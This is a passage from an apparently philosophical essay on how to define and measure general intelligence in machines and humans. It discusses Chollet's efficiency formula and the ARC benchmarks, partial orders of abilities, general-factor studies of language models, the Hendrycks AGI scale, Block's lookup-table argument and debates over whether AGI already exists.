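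They give no figures, but the arithmetic is simple. Consider a task that takes a set of yes/no signals as input and gives a single yes or no as output. Three signals can form 8 different inputs, and a function can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. With 60 signals there are about 10¹⁸ inputs, so specifying one function picked at random takes about 10¹⁸ bits. A brain that stored a thousandth of that many bits could represent almost none of these functions, and an eye sends the brain far more than 60 signals at once.

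The counting is correct, but it applies to every finite machine, so it does not show that humans are *especially* narrow. It also counts every function equally, which is the same weakness the no-free-lunch theorem has. Nearly all of these functions are lists of yes and no answers with no pattern, on which no learner could beat chance. Hassabis's defence has the opposite fault, because a cheap laptop with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable without being intelligent.

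Orderly problems that people handle badly are better evidence. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human chess player ever, loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Chollet cites experiments in which people who see a modest number of points on a plane can quickly find a nearly shortest route through them all. When asked for the longest route instead, people do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They are also good at packing flat shapes together, worse at packing solid ones, and effectively unable to pack shapes in four dimensions.

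LeCun, Goldfeder and their colleagues agree with Chollet that humans are specialists. But they want to stop using human performance as the reference point for measuring intelligence, while Chollet wants to use it openly.

### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet separates intelligence from skill. A programmer can give a system any amount of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying training data, and neither makes the system better at anything new. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks. His formula has three other main terms, each of which he states using Kolmogorov complexity, as a fraction of the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

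- *Priors* are the information about the solution that the system has before training.
- *Experience* is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the part of the solution still missing, given the system's starting state and the shortest program that would have handled the training cases perfectly.

Each task in the scope then contributes

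value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks. (The formula also averages over the possible courses of training, so a system that learns a task only some of the time gets less credit.)

Suppose the shortest solution to a puzzle is 100 bits long, and set value and skill at 1. One learner starts with 20 of those bits, gets 30 from training and has to work out the other 50, so it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. A slower learner needs the same training bits several times, which raises its experience to 0.8, so it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. A program with the whole solution built in has nothing to work out, so its generalisation difficulty is zero and it scores zero, even though its answers are perfect. A chess program can therefore beat a champion without being intelligent in Chollet's sense.

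*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet would probably not object, since he offers his definition as useful, not as the only valid one.

Humans enter the formula only through its scope and the value that someone gives each task, so Chollet needs a separate argument for including them. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. Our bodies evolved for life on the savanna but can also climb Everest and swim the Channel, so they are surprisingly general. Yet they would fail almost everywhere else in the universe, and nobody would design a fitness test for the surface of Venus. Similarly, psychologists test people only on tasks that people can do, and check whether a test predicts things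 that people value, such as success at school. Chollet does not deny that a very different intelligence could exist or have value. But he thinks human-relevant tasks are the only scope that we can meaningfully assess at present, and he concludes that an anthropocentric frame of reference "is not only legitimate, it is necessary."

A fair comparison between people and machines also has to control for priors. Chollet wants a test to assume only what people know from birth, and he takes his list from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge:

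- Objects hold together, persist when out of sight and affect one another by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals, and do so efficiently.
- Small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and an inside and an outside.

He describes the list as provisional. He also points out that many other species, especially primates, share most of this knowledge, so the list is less specific to humans than it sounds.

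### The ARC tests

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to these specifications. Each task shows about three pairs of small coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. For instance, a red shape might slide until it touches a blue one. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Every task is different and the official test tasks are secret, so in theory nobody can practise. This design holds priors and experience roughly constant, so the score can serve as a proxy for efficiency.

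ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, now runs the series. Its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes how it checked that people could do the tasks. Two people took the private part of the original test, ARC-AGI-1, and scored 97 and 98 per cent. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, between 2 and 10 members of the public tried each task, and the foundation kept only tasks that at least two of them solved, which limited the test to tasks within human ability. So when the foundation reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the tasks, it means that somebody solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

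In 2020 the best program solved about 20 per cent of ARC-AGI-1. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on it and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Some of this progress may come from practice on ARC tasks. Models receive the grids as numbers, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that, in its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 matched the numbers to the correct ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. The foundation infers that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

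ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games on a board of 64 by 64 cells. A player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't given instructions or told the aim. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go". The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans, so blind trial and error scores poorly. The foundation first chose the second-best human on each level as the baseline, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave luck too much influence. It now uses the median person among those who finished the level.

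Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember between moves. The table lists scores from the official standard harness separately from those obtained with harnesses that use the model provider's memory features.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Official standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | All leading models at launch | below 1% | – |
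| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% (ARC Prize's run) |

Models released soon after the launch did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July OpenAI objected that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run that kept the reasoning and summarised older material when space ran out. That run scored 38.3 per cent, which is nearly five times the official score rather than the tripling in the title, so the two figures may not come from the same games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Chollet accepted such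 settings as fair if they were not made for the test and were open to all customers.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. The September scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* come from games that are not public. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The foundation's "Provider Adapter" harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests. With that harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

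### What a high ARC score shows about likeness to humans

A machine that matches people on ARC-AGI-3 has learned unfamiliar games in as few moves as they need. Its performance is substantially like theirs, and sceptics who relied on the March scores have lost their evidence. The match is much weaker evidence of a similar method. Astra kept notes in its own dense algebraic shorthand, recording positions, lengths and sequences of moves, while the human players had no scratch pad. Only actions in the game count towards the score, so a player can reason for any length of time between them without lowering its score. Chollet's warning about chess applies here too. People need planning and learning to play chess well, but a program reached championship level without most of the abilities people use.

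The scores do not measure intelligence by Chollet's own formula either. Actions in a game are a reasonable measure of experience, but the formula's denominator also includes priors, and nobody has measured those of a large language model. In 2019 Chollet wrote that his kind of test should not be used on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes, and a model trained on a large share of human writing has far more. Such a model may also have practised on similar games. Claude Opus 5 appeared after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder describes a private set of puzzle games on which it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The designer of those games thinks the pattern fits training on that genre, though his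 test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

Low scores need to be interpreted just as carefully. Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's failure under the official harness came from losing its reasoning after each move. Millière and Rathkopf describe similar cases, in which a model fails for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. ARC Prize itself does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the world.

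### Tasks that humans cannot do

The third premise is the weakest, because "human tasks" can mean either tasks humans can do or tasks humans care about. On the first reading, Chollet's own examples refute the premise. Anyone can state the longest-route problem in a sentence and a computer can score the answers, yet people did poorly when researchers tested them on it. People also cannot predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence unaided, but biologists can check a program's predictions against shapes measured in the laboratory.

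ARC-AGI-3 could even be extended beyond the human range using its own methods, because several of its checks already involve no people. In one, a program makes up to a million random moves to confirm that no level after the first can be won by luck. Another tests whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions joined together, which would mean the games are too alike. These checks could also be applied to games in four dimensions, or to games whose objects vanish and reappear elsewhere, if the requirement that people can win were dropped. There would be no useful human baseline, but machines could still be ranked against one another or against the best known solution.

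If "human tasks" means tasks that humans care about, the premise is more plausible. Goldfeder and colleagues try to avoid human benchmarks with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, the ability to learn to exceed people at anything people can do and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by the speed of learning. Speed alone would bring back the problem that Chollet's denominator solves, since a system with the answer built in learns instantly. They also leave "useful" undefined and mention economic value and agreement in society as possible standards. Both are human standards, so people still choose which tasks count, although the scope is wider than Chollet's.

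People can define a measure of intelligence over a non-human range of tasks, even if Chollet is right that we would not be interested in a system whose scope had no overlap with ours. For example, a marine biologist could write a scope for octopuses that included finding crabs, opening shells and matching the colour of the seabed, and could weight each task by how much it helps an octopus survive. Humans could take the same test, but would do badly.

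There is still a practical reason to start with human tasks. Chollet asks that a good test predict success at real tasks outside it. For human abilities, we can check this against a century of test results and with plenty of willing players. Designers of a four-dimensional game would have to find out what, if anything, a high score predicted. This practical advantage doesn't support the claim that a measure of intelligence must be limited to human-like abilities.

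## Whether intelligence is one scale or many

Discussions of AI often assume that a system's scores on a range of tasks can be reduced to a single level of intelligence. On this scale, insects are near the bottom, mice are higher, humans are higher still, and superintelligent machines are above us. Forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" also assume such a scale, since intelligence can't grow exponentially unless intelligences can be ordered from lower to higher.

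Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, find a single scale of intelligence in the field's standard terms. *Narrow AI* does one kind of task, perhaps very well, but ranks below humans because it does little else. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means a machine about as capable as a human at most mental tasks. *Superintelligence*, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, greatly exceeds humans "in virtually all domains of interest".

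### From savants to strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that machines need not become human-like before they become superintelligent. Chatbots already far surpass people in some ways but struggle with tasks as basic as counting. Schneider calls such uneven systems "savant systems". Engineers would have to weaken a chatbot's strengths as well as fix its faults to make it indistinguishable from a normal human. Superintelligence may therefore surprise people who expect a human-like machine to appear first as a warning.

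A defender of the linear picture can accept all this and still hold that a machine could reach the human level with a different mix of abilities, just as climbers who take different paths to a summit all pass the three-quarter mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this comparison but deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Their wording is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they don't believe that a single capacity explains all the successes, or that any one formula for adding them up is better than all the others. They argue that if one model of general intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, another, about equally plausible model will give it a very different score. Taking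 humans as the standard doesn't help, because apes presumably have general intelligence too, and nobody has explained why apes shouldn't be the standard instead.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare intelligences by their resemblance to typical human intelligence instead of ranking them. They call an intelligence *familiar* to the degree that it resembles ours and *strange* to the degree that it differs. The resemblance can be in what a system does or in how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and they consider AI the strangest intelligence we have encountered. The terms are openly anthropocentric, but a strange intelligence may be better or worse than ours at any given task.

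This affects how we should interpret tests. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program will mislabel it. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. Critics have taken such errors as proof that these programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre error does not by itself disprove general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not disprove ours. An excellent IQ score does not prove general intelligence either. In people, the ability to solve IQ puzzles may go along with wider abilities, but that link may not hold for other kinds of minds.

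The strangeness of a system's errors is not evidence of how generally intelligent it is, but their frequency is. On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition, a system that fails in many ordinary situations achieves its goals in fewer environments, so it is less generally intelligent.

### Two profiles and the choice of weights

A list of scores may not give a ranking. Suppose, for example, that testers rate two systems from 0 to 10 on four abilities.

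| Ability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 9 | 4 |
| Recalling facts | 8 | 5 |
| Finding the way through a building | 2 | 7 |
| Reading a person's mood | 3 | 6 |

Each system is better than the other at some tasks. With equal weights, both average 5.5. A leads by 6.5 to about 5.2 if theorems and facts count double, but B leads by about 5.8 to 4.5 if navigation and moods do. A third system that scored 4, 4, 6 and 5 would rank below B whatever the weights, because B equals or beats it on every task. "More intelligent" is therefore what mathematicians call a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked until someone chooses weights.

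Weights can also introduce a human standard, for example if testers weight each ability by how much it matters in human life. Equal weights are no more neutral, because they depend on how the testers divide up the abilities. Splitting "recalling facts" into history and science would double its weight relative to the other abilities. Legg and Hutter avoided human weights by giving simpler environments more weight, but these weights depend on the reference machine used to measure simplicity.

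Averages also assume that a step from 2 to 3 is worth as much as a step from 8 to 9. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises this problem for two well-known graphs of AI progress. One shows a combined index of benchmark scores rising in roughly a straight line, and the other shows the length of the tasks that models can complete growing exponentially. The essay treats them as essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. If so, neither can settle whether intelligence itself is exploding.

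A partial order still allows many comparisons. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible standard. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale, since a machine that beat us in every domain would outrank us however the domains were weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is much less likely than one with a mixture of strengths and weaknesses, because AI systems are built so differently from us. This prediction about engineering doesn't follow from the claim that intelligence has many dimensions.

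### The general factor

The choice of weights matters less if abilities are correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single *general factor*, or *g*, explains the pattern.

To find such a factor, statisticians can look for the weighted total of test scores that captures the most variation between people. If ten tests were uncorrelated, the best total would capture only a tenth of the variation. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, it would capture (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10, or 55 per cent. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40 to 60 per cent as typical for human tests. He also cites a study in which test batteries that different people had built for seemingly different abilities produced general factors correlated above 0.95. This is a serious reply to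 Chilson and Schwitzgebel because, among humans at least, different plausible composites give similar results.

Krakauer mentions findings of a general factor in mice, and a dispute over what such factors mean that now covers many species. Several groups have also looked for a general factor in language models, using benchmarks as the tests. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer's own figure is 90 per cent, but for only 19 models and 5 benchmarks.

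### Whether the factor lies in the systems or in the tests

A general factor describes how the members of a population differ from one another. Long arms tend to go with long legs in humans, so a tailor can fit people roughly using a single number for size. That number would be useless for comparing a gibbon with a giraffe. Similarly, a general factor among mice shows that some mice do better than others on a range of tasks, but it does not put mice and humans on one scale. Likewise, a general factor among language models does not put them on the same scale as humans.

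Test scores can also correlate without any general ability. Suppose a mind has 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5, which is enough to produce the 55 per cent above. Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation of this kind for human scores in 1916, and psychologists have still not settled whether *g* causes the correlations or only summarises them.

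Language models' scores on different tests correlate for other reasons too. The models learn from much of the same text, and their makers work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Newer models are also better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicts, the general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so progress over time explains some of the factor but far from all of it.

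The results also depend on the tests. Many benchmarks measure the same thing, according to the study of 156 models, but in Krakauer's data, writing code and answering hard general-knowledge questions had a correlation of only 0.04. The number of factors also varies between studies. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, found three, roughly reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić and Gignac found one. Ilić and Gignac doubted that their factor was intelligence and thought "achievement" a better word, because the scores seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than fresh reasoning.

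Krakauer argues that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent among four from late 2024 onwards. He acknowledges that four models are too few for a firm conclusion. He also points out that most of the correlations left after subtracting the general factor are negative, with an average of −0.24. Models may be specialising, but this average is not evidence of it, because subtracting a nearly equal-weighted total from five scores makes the remainders sum to about zero, which alone produces an average correlation of around −0.25.

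### Scoring machines against an educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To test machines against this definition, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists derived from over a century of factor analysis of test scores. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrow abilities such as spatial scanning below those.

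The definition takes ten domains from the theory and makes each worth 10 points. Testers give an AI tasks adapted from human tests and add up the points, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI. The definition specifies what to test but has no fixed set of questions, so a developer can't simply train a model on the answers.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
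| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Newer models have superseded both, so the totals don't describe current systems, but the profiles are still instructive. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in every domain, so it ranks higher however the domains are weighted, but its score of 57 depends on the weights. Three of the ten domains concern memory, while deduction, planning and understanding other minds share the ten points for reasoning. If the three memory domains counted as one, GPT-5 would score about 65 and GPT-4 about 29.

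Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists developed the underlying theory independently of AI, but that the weighting and the adaptation of the tests are later decisions that need to be disclosed. It also leaves open whether an adapted test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. A reaction-time test, for instance, may reveal something about a person's nervous system but mostly reflect the hardware a model runs on.

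The domains also come from factor analysis of human test scores, which can only find abilities that vary among people and that somebody thought to test. It would never find an electric fish's sense of its surroundings. Each domain is capped at 10 points, so a machine gets no extra credit for superhuman knowledge. A brilliant scholar who was deaf and blind would lose up to 20 points for sight and hearing alone, though few people would deny that she was generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their subject is human-level AI, and their score suits that purpose, but it would be a poor measure of strange intelligence.

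### Rating what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, begin by rating every test question on 18 scales that they wrote, each for one kind of demand a question can make. Eleven are for mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are for fields of knowledge. The other two are for length and unfamiliarity, which make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Each scale runs from 0 to 5, where 5 includes anything higher.

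The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the researchers averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement.

Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it has an even chance of answering correctly, counting only questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the hardest of those questions 500 times in the test would lower that percentage to below 40, but the model's ability would still be 4.3.

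The resulting profiles can explain particular failures. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is too low. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from a question's demands whether a model would answer correctly. The program ranked a random success above a random failure about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On benchmarks it had not seen, the figure was 75 per cent.

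The models ranged from the old Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1, and newer models have since replaced them all. Some of their profiles crossed, as A's and B's do above. Large models did best on knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step, even fairly small ones, gained on logic and on understanding other minds. These differences support Chilson and Schwitzgebel, though perhaps not their phrase "massively multidimensional", because six of the scales predicted success almost as well as all 18. But all the questions were in text, and a wider range of tasks might need more scales.

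Each model's scores come from its own answers, so they do not depend on which other machines the researchers test. In factor analysis, by contrast, adding new models can change every model's scores. But Zhou and colleagues did refer to people when they set the levels. For the knowledge scales, they thought of stages of schooling, from elementary school to graduate study, and noticed that roughly one person in 10 could answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question, and so on. They adopted this pattern as a rule of thumb for all the scales. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) goes further, using human test data to calibrate such scales to the world population.

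The rule does not always fit. In one of their examples, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. They suggest that this puzzle may demand level 4 in understanding other minds, which by the rule only one person in 1,000 could manage, yet most five-year-olds get it right. If the levels mean different things on different scales, an ability of 4 on one is not comparable with an ability of 4 on another.

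In the supplement to the version that *Nature* published in 2026, Zhou and colleagues accept that "all taxonomies are culture-laden", partly because people have to be able to understand them. Still, humans have a smaller role in their method than in Hendrycks and colleagues' score. They help to set the unit but not a ceiling, and the method does not require a total, which would need weights. The unit stops working at about level 11, where the rule would call for one person in ten billion, because there are fewer than ten billion people.

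## Whether we could recognise a mind very unlike ours

Every measure described so far scores a system's behaviour, such as conversation, game play or answers to test questions, so we can judge a strange mind without knowing how it works. But a high score is good evidence of a mind only if mindless things are unlikely to get one, and a very strange mind might do nothing we know how to score.

### Block's table of conversations

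In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program picked out the word "father" and might reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It understood nothing, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), uses this story to show the danger of defining intelligence by a human judge's verdict. Judges can be gullible, but they can also be too strict if they reject an intelligent machine because its style of thought is "machinish".

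Block therefore drops the judge and considers a stronger definition, on which conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He describes a machine that meets this definition but has "the intelligence of a toaster". People could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing all the ones in which the second speaker's replies make sense, writing those replies as his Aunt Bertha might have given them. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue like this for an hour on any subject, only by looking up stored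 replies.

Block concludes that sensible behaviour is never enough for intelligence, because the kind of processing that produces it also matters. He calls this view *psychologism*. One might object that every machine would then owe its intelligence to its programmers. Block replies that a machine with general methods of learning and problem-solving would think up its own answers, whereas the programmers had already thought of every joke in the table. The table would be no more intelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, without programmers, because its processing would be just as simple.

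No one could build the table, because it would be too large. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences. He supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But a definition of intelligence has to fit every possible case, so a single conceivable counterexample refutes it. We can reject a definition without having a better one, as we would if a definition of "life" implied that paper clips are alive.

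The example counts against any definition by performance, including Legg and Hutter's, which needs no human judge. It counts less against tests, because no real machine can store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. A machine that talks sensibly for hours about things its makers did not foresee must therefore work out many of its replies in some way that takes less storage. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted to build this into the definition by requiring that a system avoid explosive growth in the number of possibilities it has to search. Block points out that adding a condition on internal processing concedes his main claim. He also warns that a machine with a smaller table and tricks like Weizenbaum's might converse as well as most people, who ramble and lose interest. Longer and more varied tests make such tricks less likely to succeed but cannot rule them out.

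### Whether machines face a higher standard than people

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego concluded that AI systems with general intelligence already exist. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes the levels of evidence they use. The first is holding an adequate conversation, and the second is expert work in several fields, such as winning gold medals in academic olympiads. The researchers think leading language models have reached both. Few humans reach the third level, which is making revolutionary discoveries. Johnson also mentions a 2025 Turing test at the university in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they judged the actual humans to be human.

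In the comment, excerpted by the philosophy news site Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and his co-authors observe that when we judge other people's intelligence, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads". We rely on behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and they want us to judge machines the same way. They regard stricter demands as anthropocentric bias. For example, they argue that people who insist intelligence needs a body would still consider a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio.

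Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, replied in the comments on the post. He argues that we first understand intelligence through what we ourselves do. We attribute it to others when we have reason to think they are doing something "appropriately similar", which takes more than producing the same outputs. If we know that an answer came from a person with a normal brain and no phone, we have evidence about how that person produced it. He compares this with shopping for fruit. A quick look is usually enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if we knew that skilled people had been making imitation fruit and putting it in the shops.

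Maudlin is right that a fair judgement can treat the two cases differently. Buckner asked researchers to apply the same scepticism to humans and animals, but the same scepticism can lead to different verdicts when the background evidence differs. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so we should expect them to sound like us whether or not they think. That is a reason to look for better evidence, such as success on problems that no one had written about. But when another commenter asked Maudlin whether any level of performance would persuade him, he said no, and added that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe. We can be sure that Block's table is unintelligent only because we know exactly what it does. Maudlin's claim about language models assumes that they are unintelligent too,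 which is the point in dispute.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) claims that we know what language models do. They are trained statistically to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, and Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain their behaviour without appealing to intelligence. He would accept that a system had artificial general intelligence only on evidence that its known mechanism could not fully explain what it did.

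This standard is too demanding, because neuroscientists may one day fully explain the human brain, and nobody would then conclude that humans had never been intelligent. Knowing what training rewards is also different from knowing what it produced. Natural selection rewards reproduction, but a biologist can't work out from that alone how a bat catches a moth. Bergen makes a similar point about language models when he tells Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

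Another objection is that Chen and his co-authors are themselves anthropocentric. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. In another comment under the Daily Nous post, Daniel Story points out that some things human minds do, such as controlling movement, involve a body. The alien on the radio might be intelligent, but by this definition it would lack general intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that Chen and his co-authors slip from "general intelligence" to the narrower term "artificial general intelligence".

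Chen and his co-authors could answer that motor control isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions. Under either answer, an alien that was brilliant at its own tasks and hopeless at ours would still fail. As with Turing's game, its failure would be poor evidence that it lacked general intelligence. According to Johnson, the four researchers note that an octopus can control its eight arms independently and that we cannot, and they don't count this against us. By the same reasoning, an octopus's inability to do algebra should not count against it.

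### An alien made of silicon

Maudlin does not require a mind to be made of flesh. He writes that he would more readily attribute intelligence to a silicon-based alien than to a present-day computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved, somewhat as we did, whereas a large team of engineers built the computer. On the question of material, he agrees with most philosophers of mind, who accept some form of *multiple realisability*. This is the claim that the same mental state can occur in different materials, much as a clock can keep time with a pendulum or a quartz crystal. Hilary Putnam made the idea prominent in the 1960s. He argued that if an octopus can be in pain, pain cannot simply be a particular state of a mammal's brain.

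But Maudlin's preference for evolved beings is hard to defend as more than a rule of thumb. Suppose engineers built a copy of the alien that processed information exactly as the original does. If intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, the two must be equally intelligent, although only one of them evolved. The alien's history is still useful as evidence, because a being that evolved on a distant planet can't have learned to imitate human conversation. We therefore have less reason to suspect that its good answers came from humans. Once we could examine how the alien worked, we would have little use for its history.

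It is also unclear how similar the processing has to be. Block imagines meeting Martians whose behaviour is indistinguishable from ours. We trade with them, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists from both planets then discover that Martian and human minds work very differently, as if two teams of engineers had made different choices throughout. One team might have stored information as English sentences and written complicated rules for reasoning with them, while the other translated everything into a logical notation first so that the rules could be simpler. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent.

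The Martians differ from us more than ordinary cases of multiple realisability do. A silicon copy of a human mind would be like the same program running on a different computer, but the Martians have a different program. Maudlin's phrase "appropriately similar" doesn't settle whether they qualify. He also admits that we do not yet know how we produce intelligent behaviour, so nobody can currently measure how far a Martian's method departs from ours.

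Block needs much less knowledge of the human case, because he excludes certain kinds of processing without requiring any particular kind. His view therefore allows for minds that work in ways we have never thought of. But he cannot say exactly which kinds of processing to exclude. He writes that intelligence requires some "richness" of processing, perhaps the use of general principles of learning and problem-solving, and that he wishes he could say more.

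Block also imagines a computer that calculates the movement of every particle in your body to work out what you would type in reply to any question. The processing is complex, but he suspects that the computer would only be calculating your thoughts, without thinking them. He acknowledges that his argument is incomplete, and many philosophers would say that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a thinking brain does think. We can be confident about the table, the simplest case, but much less so about complex systems that resemble neither it nor us.

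### Davidson and the untranslatable language

Block's Martians were at least easy to recognise, since they wrote for our journals. Suppose instead that visitors arrived and made complicated sounds to one another, and that linguists could never translate any of them. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that it makes no sense to credit such beings with a language, or with a set of concepts wholly different from ours. His target was *conceptual relativism*, the doctrine that different people or periods organise experience by concepts so different that what is real for one may not be real for another. The argument runs roughly as follows:

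1. Creatures that have thoughts and concepts of the kind at issue have a language, and their concepts are wholly different from ours only if we could translate no significant part of that language.
2. Sounds are speech only if they express beliefs and intentions, and we cannot attribute such detailed beliefs and intentions to a speaker unless we can interpret the sounds.
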